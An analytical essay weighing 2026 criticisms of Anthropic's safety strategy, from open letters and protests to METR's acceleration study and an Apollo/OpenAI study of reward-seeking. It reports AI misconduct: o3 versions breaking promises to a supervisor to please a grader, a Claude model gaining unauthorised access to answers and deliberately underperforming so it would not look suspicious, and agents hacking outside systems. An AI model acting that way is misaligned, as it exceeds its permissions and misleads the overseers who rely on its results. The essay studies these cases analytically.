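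**The company "uses safety branding".** Anthropic would probably agree that its reputation helps it, since its strategy is to make companies compete on safety, and that requires advertising it. The critics make the stronger claim that Anthropic advertises more safety than it delivers. The warnings in the prospectus are poor evidence of this, since American law requires companies to disclose serious risks before they sell shares. Hubinger's admission is better evidence. He is Anthropic's head of alignment science and sees no plan for aligning superintelligence, so the company is asking for a lot of trust when it courts recruits and customers as the safe choice.

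Anthropic did loosen its safety pledges in February, but saying it "quietly weakened" them is unfair, because the press covered the change at the time. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, a researcher named Khlaaf even criticized the change as "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business."

**It "lobbied for self-serving regulation".** The centre itself charges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. This is easier to check because it does not require knowing the company's motives. The Future of Life Institute cites as examples a 2024 California bill, which Anthropic would not support until legislators removed key provisions, and the draft federal bill of October.

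The claim that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" could mean that Anthropic's work carries a serious risk of catastrophe. Hubinger appears to agree with that, and Amodei would dispute only the size of the risk. The claim could also mean that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, but nothing in the statement supports that. Many readers probably took it in the second sense, because people usually judge a company against its competitors.

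**Anthropic is making a "reckless attempt to amass power".** The evidence for this charge is weakest if it means a deliberate plan. The charge is more persuasive as a description of where the company's strategy leads. Whoever achieves RSI first may gain enormous power, whatever they intended, and Anthropic is trying to be at the front when that happens. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, seemed to have this in mind when he spoke of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good."

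The Future of Life Institute also quotes the signatories as saying "we must curb Anthropic's political influence." That line is not in the published statement and may come from an earlier draft. Without that line, the signatories ask people to "reject" Anthropic's ambitions but make no specific demand, such as a law, a pause or a boycott.

### Who signed, and who did not

The site listed 92 people on 18 November. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), an article on the Swiss news site Watson, reported about 430 signatories by the following evening. The total passed 1,000 by 24 November. Anyone could sign by giving a name and an email address, so the first 92 names are more informative than the later totals, which mostly measure publicity.

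Roughly a quarter of the 92 signatories work on AI safety or campaign about it. They include Hendrycks and Tegmark; Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution; and Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI. Elmore signed, along with the founder of PauseAI and the head of its global organisation. Several academics who do technical safety research also signed, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Stephen Casper of Harvard, as did Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

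Most of the other signatories are known for work in other fields. They include about a dozen mathematicians, three of them Fields Medallists, as well as Nobel laureates in economics and physics, law professors, philosophers, novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Their signatures show that distrust of Anthropic has spread well beyond specialists, but add little expert judgement about how safely the company trains its models.

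The strangest allies are the technologists who want less regulation or faster progress. One signatory, Guillaume Verdon, founded effective accelerationism, a movement to build AI as quickly as possible. George Hotz also signed, as did Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open models that anyone can download. Igor Babuschkin, another signatory, co-founded Elon Musk's xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and now runs his own AI company.

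People who disagree about how dangerous RSI is can sign the same three sentences, because the signatories report that Anthropic considers it dangerous without quite asserting that it is, and they never mention extinction. Someone who thinks the danger is real can object that Anthropic is creating it, while someone who thinks it is exaggerated can object that Anthropic is using fear to gain power and favourable laws. Khlaaf, who is not among the 92 signatories, faults Anthropic for paying too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that present chatbots do, which is close to the opposite of Tegmark's complaint.

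Nobody on the original list was from METR, Redwood Research (which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy) or Apollo Research (which tests models for deception). These are some of the most established independent groups in technical AI safety. Their absence is weak evidence either way about whether their staff agree with the statement. They might disagree with it, but such groups also have practical reasons to stay out of a campaign against a company whose models they study. METR in particular needs Anthropic's cooperation to review its risk reports, and Hendrycks has claimed that some groups were afraid to sign.

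Judging by the list, campaigners and academics in the safety community were much more willing to condemn Anthropic in public than people who evaluate its models. Some of this division is old, since the founders of pause campaigns were never likely to approve of a frontier developer. The signatures of Irving and the academic researchers are better evidence that opinion has changed, but it is hard to say how much without knowing what each of them thought of Anthropic a few years ago.

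### The protest of 19 November

KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported that the protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing had a counterpart in New York. Coxon spoke in San Francisco, as did David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who had signed the statement.

By early afternoon the crowd had thinned, and police arrested at least four people for blocking the front doors, including Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI. A police lieutenant said those arrested would receive a ticket and a court date, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026).

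The protesters' main demand, a ban on RSI, was more specific than anything in the statement, and an accelerationist could not accept it. Some protesters had other worries, such as an AI bubble. But the demand is less clear than it sounds. Pho describes RSI as AI systems designing, training or refining themselves, and a ban on that might cover much of what frontier companies already do. KQED describes it as AI building its own successor autonomously. A ban based on that definition might still allow Anthropic to let Claude write nearly all its code, provided that people chose the experiments and approved the results. Anyone drafting such a law would have to decide how much human involvement is enough, and the companies would have a strong incentive to keep a person nominally in charge.

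### Why single out Anthropic?

The introduction to *The MisAnthropic Statement* concedes that other frontier companies are also trying to automate AI research, and Anthropic's defenders say those companies do it with fewer safeguards. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff took the stakes less seriously than Anthropic's did, and an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. If critics campaign hardest against the company that talks most about safety, other companies may decide it is wiser not to make safety commitments.

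Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on recursive self-improvement (RSI). His institute's evidence does not establish this, because all of it concerns Anthropic and none of it compares the company with OpenAI or Google. Anthropic may look worse only because it has disclosed more.

Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Researchers could believe this and still prefer Anthropic to any particular rival in the same position. If the first company to build superintelligence is the most likely to lose control of it, then the company in the lead is the most dangerous, even if it is also the most careful. Adler also said that Anthropic does not speak for the AI safety community. Legislators who assume it does may take its proposals as the most that anyone worried about AI would ask for.

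The signatories of the statement answer differently, saying that only Anthropic uses a reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political aims. This explains why they would want to correct the public's impression of Anthropic in particular, but it does not show that Anthropic is more dangerous than a company with no such reputation.

The critics also argue that fear of worse rivals can justify almost anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace gives developers a reason to loosen them further. Each company can blame its rivals, and may be right about them. But by the same reasoning, Anthropic could not end the cycle by stopping alone. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, therefore asks Anthropic to stop its drive for RSI immediately and to push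 for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too.

Elmore writes that if campaigners spared Anthropic and brought down OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, they would have won Anthropic's race for it. She therefore wants a pause that covers every frontier developer. This answers the objection that Anthropic's rivals are worse, as long as the campaign ends in a pause. A campaign that only damaged Anthropic, by driving away recruits or customers or weakening its influence in Congress, would leave the same race to companies that Elmore considers no better.

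## The case that Anthropic is better than its rivals but inadequate

Some critics praise some of Anthropic's decisions, attack others, and keep trying to persuade its leaders. They accept that a careful company can do some good at the frontier. But they think Anthropic doesn't act as if it believes its own warnings, and that it may be far from careful enough even if it is more careful than its rivals.

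Mowshowitz, who called Anthropic "a frustrating company" in October, is probably the clearest example of this view. He credited it with bold stands, an unusual governance structure and a relatively strong safety culture, though he thinks that culture is still inadequate. He wrote that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment."

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer CA23 (2026) gives Anthropic more specific credit in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*. CA23 thinks Anthropic's models obviously misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary use, that commercial success gives the company useful influence over policy, and that it has probably made some competitors adopt safety practices they would otherwise have skipped. The last point concedes part of Amodei's "race to the top" argument.

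CA23 nevertheless calls the strategy deeply flawed. CA23 infers from Anthropic's actions that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause there to use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on a pivotal act. Anthropic has published no such plan, though Amodei says democracies should use their lead in a similar way. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which would leave very little time for the research that is supposed to make the plan safe.

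### Nathan Calvin's nine criticisms

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI published his list in October, after Anthropic responded to criticism of its leaked draft bill. He wanted to know what kind of company Anthropic had become. Amodei said he was a fan of Calvin's investigative work on behalf of AI safety, and that a company of Anthropic's size should face harsh criticism "basically every day."

The first four items concern Anthropic's efforts to make AI more powerful. The company had set up a team to design its own chips and made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. Claude was "leading" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks, and the company was using huge amounts of computing power to speed up its own research. Amodei answered that all four were ordinary business and predated his September call for pacing.

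That is a reasonable answer on the chips and the computing deals. A frontier developer has to arrange its computing supply well in advance, and could use it for safety research or for serving customers. It is a poor answer on the other two. Using Claude to develop Claude's successors is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei had just urged companies to treat with great caution. Anthropic began the work before he said so, which explains how it got into it. But Calvin could still ask what the company had changed since, and in October Amodei could point to little beyond the promise of embedded evaluators.

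Calvin's fifth item was version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The sixth was a separate "frontier compliance framework". Calvin said Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker document of this kind alongside its main policy, and that the framework had no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

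This argument has some merit, since nobody writing a policy in 2023 could know which dangers would matter in 2026. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is very inconvenient, which is also when a company will most want flexibility. The gap on internal deployment seems more serious than it sounds, because a model can speed up AI research or escape its developer's control without any customer having used it. A framework that binds Anthropic only at release would not cover the stage at which recursive self-improvement happens.

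The last three items concern what Anthropic told other people:

- In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic attributed incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers to "misconfiguration" and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals.
- After the White House signed a voluntary accord on AI with the leading companies, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place."
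- It gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

Amodei took responsibility and agreed that Anthropic could have handled all three better. Mowshowitz understood him to think also that some such mistakes were to be expected, because a company that never makes any is being too cautious.

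All three mistakes favored Anthropic. Each made Claude look safer, Anthropic's racing look more necessary, or the company harder to stop. A company that talks to as many officials as Anthropic does will sometimes get things wrong, but if the errors were random, some should have gone against its interests. However, Calvin was compiling criticisms and would have had no reason to include an error that hurt Anthropic, so three examples don't prove a pattern. The draft bill is the most worrying of the three, because a bill takes longer to write than a remark and presumably more people read it before it went out. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the bill made some safety advocates "viscerally angry" and that the company promised changes.

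Amodei's main defence was that the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the same year "far outweigh" Calvin's list. The nine decisions he cited show that Anthropic will give up revenue and political favour, but none was a decision to train models more slowly or to use them less in research. Calvin's third to sixth items are mostly about whether Anthropic would do that, so Amodei could be right about every sacrifice he named without answering them.

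### Judging Anthropic by its own beliefs

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res, 2026) makes a more general complaint about Anthropic's conduct. Soares is a harsher critic than Calvin or Mowshowitz and believes Anthropic should not exist, but this argument doesn't depend on that belief.

Soares says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. He is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. On this view, Anthropic would have to do everything it could to end the race, as well as run it carefully.

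As an example of Anthropic falling short, Soares describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei talked about Coxon's resignation instead and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately. Hubinger, who works for Amodei, had given a plain public answer to much the same question. One evasive interview is weak evidence about Amodei, who has written long essays on the dangers of AI. But the public is unlikely to accept expensive restrictions on AI if the executives asking for them won't say plainly what they are afraid of.

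Amodei's best reply to Soares is probably his record on legislation. He described it at length in December, after Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about AI safety laws, but that it was now time to judge the company by its actions. A Chinese news article, 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), summarises his response to Bullock.

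Amodei wrote that in 2024 he personally drafted alternative structures for SB 1047, the California bill that Anthropic's critics accuse it of weakening. He said every big AI company hated the bill, and he thought the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them was neutral. He also phoned the governor. After California passed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic pressed for stronger laws in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and Amodei believes the company played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. Anthropic also paid for a campaign against Leading the Future, a group that opposes AI regulation.

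If this is accurate, Anthropic has done a good deal to change the circumstances, and Calvin's list omits most of it. But the account is Amodei's own, and some of it supports Bullock. Amodei admitted he had never read the draft federal bill, which he described as an attempt to put Anthropic's ideas into legislative language at the request of some congressional offices. He said he would have read every word twice for a serious legislative push. Federal law is where Anthropic could do most to slow its competitors, so it is odd that its chief executive paid less attention to this text than to a state bill two years earlier. He promised to take part in the lobbying personally from then on.

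Many readers were angry for the opposite reason. The post had nearly 1.9 million views, and some people replied asking why the head of a private AI company was designing American law at all. Anthropic can't easily satisfy both groups, because the more it does to bring about regulation, the more it looks like a company writing its own rules.

### Mowshowitz's objection to careful engineering

Calvin, Soares and Bullock all think Anthropic should act differently. Mowshowitz has a more basic worry, which would remain even if Anthropic fixed everything on Calvin's list.

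In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Amodei's position the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which developers can bring the risks of AI down to an acceptable level by doing their jobs very well and being moderately cautious. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. According to his October summary, METR had questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the current risk was low. He doubts that the theory holds for much more capable systems.

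The doubt matters because the race to the top depends on the theory. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic competes to build superintelligence, which pushes rivals to build it faster, and also competes on safety practices, which pushes them to be more careful. Whether the added care is worth the added speed depends on how much the best safety practices achieve.

Suppose, for illustration, that careless development carries a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. If the best available practices reduce that to 1 percent, spreading them through the industry justifies a lot of acceleration. If they only reduce it to 40 percent, Anthropic has sped up development while barely reducing the danger, and used up time in which researchers might have found better practices. Mowshowitz thinks the truth is closer to the second case. He calls Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate", and adds that Amodei himself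 admits a company can set an example from second place.

He has a smaller doubt about Amodei's hiring example. He suspects that candidates, wanting to fit in at Anthropic, may say a responsible practice attracted them, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

CA23 reaches a similar conclusion from the other direction, writing that Anthropic's strategy might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment were negligible. So much of the disagreement about Anthropic is about how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks the problem is difficult but within reach of Anthropic's methods should probably admire the company and want it to fix its mistakes. If the problem is much harder than that, Mowshowitz writes, things look "rather grim for everyone," and anyone who believes this should be worried about every developer.

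Mowshowitz is a little unfair to Amodei here, because Amodei doesn't claim that existing methods are good enough. He wants to slow down to give alignment research more time, which assumes that researchers will find better methods. That assumption makes Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence more awkward. Without a plan, the company has no procedure to carry out excellently, and Amodei is relying on research that nobody has done.

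Mowshowitz doesn't prove his side in these posts either. He says how hard he believes alignment is and works out what follows. But Amodei needs better evidence than Mowshowitz does, because if Amodei is wrong, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. If Mowshowitz is wrong, the benefits of AI arrive somewhat later, and Amodei is right that people would die because of the delay.

### What training teaches a model to want

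Research published in 2026 gives some evidence on how hard alignment is. One of the most relevant studies came from Apollo Research and OpenAI in July. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever scored well.

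Developers hope that a model trained this way will learn to do what they intended, but it could instead learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

The researchers got around this by changing what the model believed about its grader. They wrote many fictional documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as the model's users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy did what it had been trained to believe the grader wanted, the model was following the grader. The size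 of the difference between the copies measured how strongly.

The researchers set two authorities against each other because, in early trials, models told about only one authority's wishes sometimes inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. They put the preferences in training documents rather than in the model's instructions, which made the model less likely to recognise a test. To check the method, they applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, they correctly identified the authority each time.

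They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a single training run. Most of the tests used trivial choices of programming style with no correct answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little, so training seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

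In one test of honesty, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87 percent was close to its rate before it had seen any documents. So the documents made a model that usually broke its promises keep them, by convincing it that the grader rewarded honesty; they did not corrupt an honest model. The researchers take this as some evidence that the late version's good behaviour depends on what it expects to be rewarded.

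The study has important limits. OpenAI had trained these versions for capability but not yet for safety, so they were not products anyone could use. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, nearly all of which involved programming. In some tests, the models often failed to recall what they had learned from the documents.

Amodei's supporters can fairly say that the experiment shows what happens when a developer leaves out safety training, which Anthropic does not do, and that researchers found and measured the fault, as a careful industry should. Anthropic has looked for the same fault in its own models and published what it found. According to Højmark and colleagues, its researchers identified internal signals that Claude Fable 5 was keeping track of its grader. Suppressing these signals changed the model's behaviour. This is a promising start because it suggests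 that developers may one day correct the motive directly, without having to infer it from behaviour.

Mowshowitz's side can also find much support in the study. The reward-seeking could have arisen without carelessness at OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues think ordinary capability training can produce it as a side effect, and they expect more of it as companies do more of that training. They also doubt the usual remedies will be enough. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets the same score as one that shares its developer's aims, so training doesn't favor the second. Safety training might even make matters worse if it only teaches the model what graders reward in safety tests.

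Test results would then be much less informative than they seem. The researchers describe one case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a choice between the grader and the users as a test and sided with the users. A company could follow the best current practice, get excellent results on every alignment test, and still not know what its model would do when nobody was grading it.

I doubt that operational excellence can solve this problem, at least with current methods, because the problem damages the measurements that a careful developer would rely on. The study doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. The researchers tested OpenAI's models, so we can't tell from this study how much reward-seeking would have survived Anthropic's safety training.

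The evidence on finished models is thinner, but it fits the view that Anthropic is better than its rivals but inadequate. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. This somewhat supports CA23's claim that Claude models behave better. However, Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

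## Whether leading the race makes the industry safer

A leading developer may make its rivals more careful, but it may also make them work faster, which leaves less time to learn how to control the models. Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the total risk from AI is true only if the added care outweighs both the lost time and the danger from Anthropic's own models.

Both effects depend on what rivals would have done anyway, so much of the evidence people cite is irrelevant. Anthropic could be moving very fast without having made OpenAI or Google any faster. Better evidence that it sped them up would be that a rival changed its research plans because of a Claude model or copied a technique Anthropic found first. Evidence that safety practices spread should likewise show that a rival adopted one because of Anthropic, not because of a new law or a scandal of its own, and that the practice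 makes a catastrophe less likely.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

The most careful study of Anthropic's speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data.

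METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the METR team was not unanimous.

The public part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

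METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, mostly by helping people do research. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even if they were right, the company's models were improving only about twice as fast, presumably because quick experiments still have to wait for training runs and many experiments produce nothing useful.

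Anthropic's own figure, that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI development tasks, has a similar weakness, because it doesn't measure how much each task matters. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Claude therefore probably leads much of the routine work but little of the work that determines how good the next model is. That could change quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

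Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Partway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That is a pity, because a company that says it races for the sake of safety should be able to show how much of its effort goes to safety.

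Karpf had predicted that evaluators would end up looking for jobs at Anthropic. One member of METR's team had discussed a role there but declined the offer, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to verify, Brinsa reports. He defended them, saying that the details were valuable business secrets and that competitors could use them to speed up their own research. If he is right about competitors, secrecy does some good for safety as well as for business. But in that case, Anthropic's research has also produced knowledge that would speed up its rivals if it got out, and researchers often move between these companies.

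### Whether Anthropic speeds up everyone else

The field was already accelerating before the period in which METR found Anthropic's speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score by any developer on Epoch's index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more reinforcement learning across the leading labs.

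OpenAI has sped up recently too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at how well 13 OpenAI models, once pretrained, predicted text from the company's own codebase. They estimate that the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models that same month, probably too late for them to have prompted the OpenAI models that began the trend.

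AI development would very likely be accelerating even if Anthropic did not exist. That helps Amodei's case but doesn't settle it, because Anthropic could still be adding to the acceleration.

Leading the race could speed up AI development by bringing in money. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. More revenue pays for more computing power, and Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion worth of it. METR's finding suggests that such deals did not cause the speed-up so far, so they matter mostly for future progress. Some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI, so only part of Anthropic's revenue is new money for the field.

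Competitive pressure and imitation are harder to measure. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left around the end of August, believes the company did a lot of harm through both. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) accuses Anthropic of pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and of speeding up Chinese AI development through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Zarkesh is judging from his experience at the company, and nobody has measured the harm. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, so he and Zarkesh disagree about how large the effect is and what Anthropic gains in return.

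### Which practices have spread

The Responsible Scaling Policy is probably Amodei's best historical example of a race to the top. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did the same the next May. That order fits his argument. But METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to the whole industry, and the British government was asking companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic made it easier for rivals to follow by going first, but those rivals may well have published something anyway.

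Embedded evaluators are a more recent test. Amodei proposed them in September and unilaterally committed Anthropic to them. Later that month, the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that, by Amodei's account, "advocated similar steps across the industry." On the face of it, one company's promise became an industry-wide agreement within weeks.

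The earlier history supports this theory less well. METR's staff had started work at Anthropic in August, before Amodei's essay, but OpenAI had let outsiders in too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents, in the form it had up to 21 July. They found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected the live system. METR has also investigated how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was therefore already accepting a version of the practice before Amodei called on the industry to adopt it. His proposal went further mainly in making the access continuous and asking governments to require it.

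It is also hard to say why the accord took the form it did. Amodei's essay, the Hugging Face incident, and the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation may each have influenced it. If Anthropic did persuade the White House, it did so by lobbying, whereas in Amodei's hiring example companies copy each other to win recruits. Lobbying might not require the best model, though officials would probably listen less to a company far behind the frontier.

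Anthropic therefore deserves some credit for making outside evaluation more common, though there is little evidence that it caused the change. It is also unclear how much outside evaluation reduces risk. METR's stay at Anthropic produced a useful public warning about acceleration, but it also showed that a company can call off a check midway and remove most of the best evidence from the report. Rivals are free to copy those terms too.

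### "You can't do safety from second place"

Critics often quote this sentence to summarize Anthropic's strategy. It reached a wide audience through Nathan Calvin's October list, which presents it as Anthropic's comment on the White House accord.

The remark looks worse in context, because the companies had just agreed to take some precautions together and Anthropic responded with a reason to keep competing. It is also self-defeating if taken literally. If only the leader can do safety, then OpenAI and every other company have the same reason to overtake Anthropic that Anthropic has to stay ahead.

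Amodei wrote in a November footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, though not "quite as powerfully". He called the opposite view a common assumption but didn't mention that Anthropic had encouraged it two months earlier. The footnote is much more believable than that earlier view, and Anthropic's history supports it. The company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy about six months before it says it first pushed the frontier.

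On the footnote's version, Anthropic would lose some influence by falling slightly behind, and it could weigh that loss against the time gained. The slogan implies that almost any sacrifice of safety is worth making to avoid second place, so staff who believed it would find it very hard to support a slowdown that let a rival pass them.

### Zarkesh's argument about trust

Zarkesh thinks many of them do believe something like it. Zarkesh joined in October 2024 and quit partly because of lost confidence that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, which is almost exactly what Amodei claims. The letter, dated 26 November, describes Amodei as driven by immense care for the world and doesn't attack anyone's motives. It gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for bringing in evaluators, delaying its next training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

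According to this argument, people who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. They then find it easier to justify compromises that protect its position, and they need very strong reasons to make any decision that might lose it. Zarkesh says Anthropic's strategy moved in this direction over time. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually saw progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

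The next step in the argument is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep distrusting the other companies, because it uses that distrust to justify racing. If Sam Altman proved reasonably trustworthy, Anthropic's acceleration would be harder to defend, and employees who had built their identities around doing good would have to consider that their work might be harmful. Zarkesh reports going through this personally and seeing the full extent of the motivated reasoning only after leaving. Slowing the frontier requires companies to trust each other over many ambiguous cases, so Anthropic's distrust also makes it a worse partner in any agreement to stop racing.

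Coxon similarly says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. He had been there for only four months, and he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. People who resign over a company's strategy are likely to think poorly of the beliefs behind it, so these two accounts are not a fair sample of staff opinion.

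Some distrust of other labs is also reasonable. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they did not trust its leaders, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the general suspicion that other labs don't take the danger seriously has become harder to maintain. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) found that by late July, people across the competing labs increasingly shared Anthropic's main worry, that AI is moving too fast to control.

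Zarkesh's argument is hard to test because almost any behaviour can be made to fit it. The letter predicts that there will be "perfectly reasonable arguments" against nearly every way of pacing AI, and that even Anthropic may struggle to separate those arguments from its competitive interests. A good objection could then look identical to a self-serving one. Still, a case that tests the prediction fairly well arose soon afterwards.

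### The exchange over limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way for companies to agree on when to stop. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recommended a measure called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and published OpenAI's figures for it. Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea of shared limits on 30 November.

Loss and perplexity measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The loss for the whole text is the average over all tokens, and a better model has a lower loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a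 perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's test text falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects today's main ways of checking alignment to keep getting weaker as models become better at recognizing tests. He therefore proposed common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

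Safety writers liked the disclosure more than the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing the data even though doing so hurt the company, and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's comment, "More than Anthropic did!" Zarkesh called it "a true olive branch", but noted that OpenAI might expect such a limit to work in its favor.

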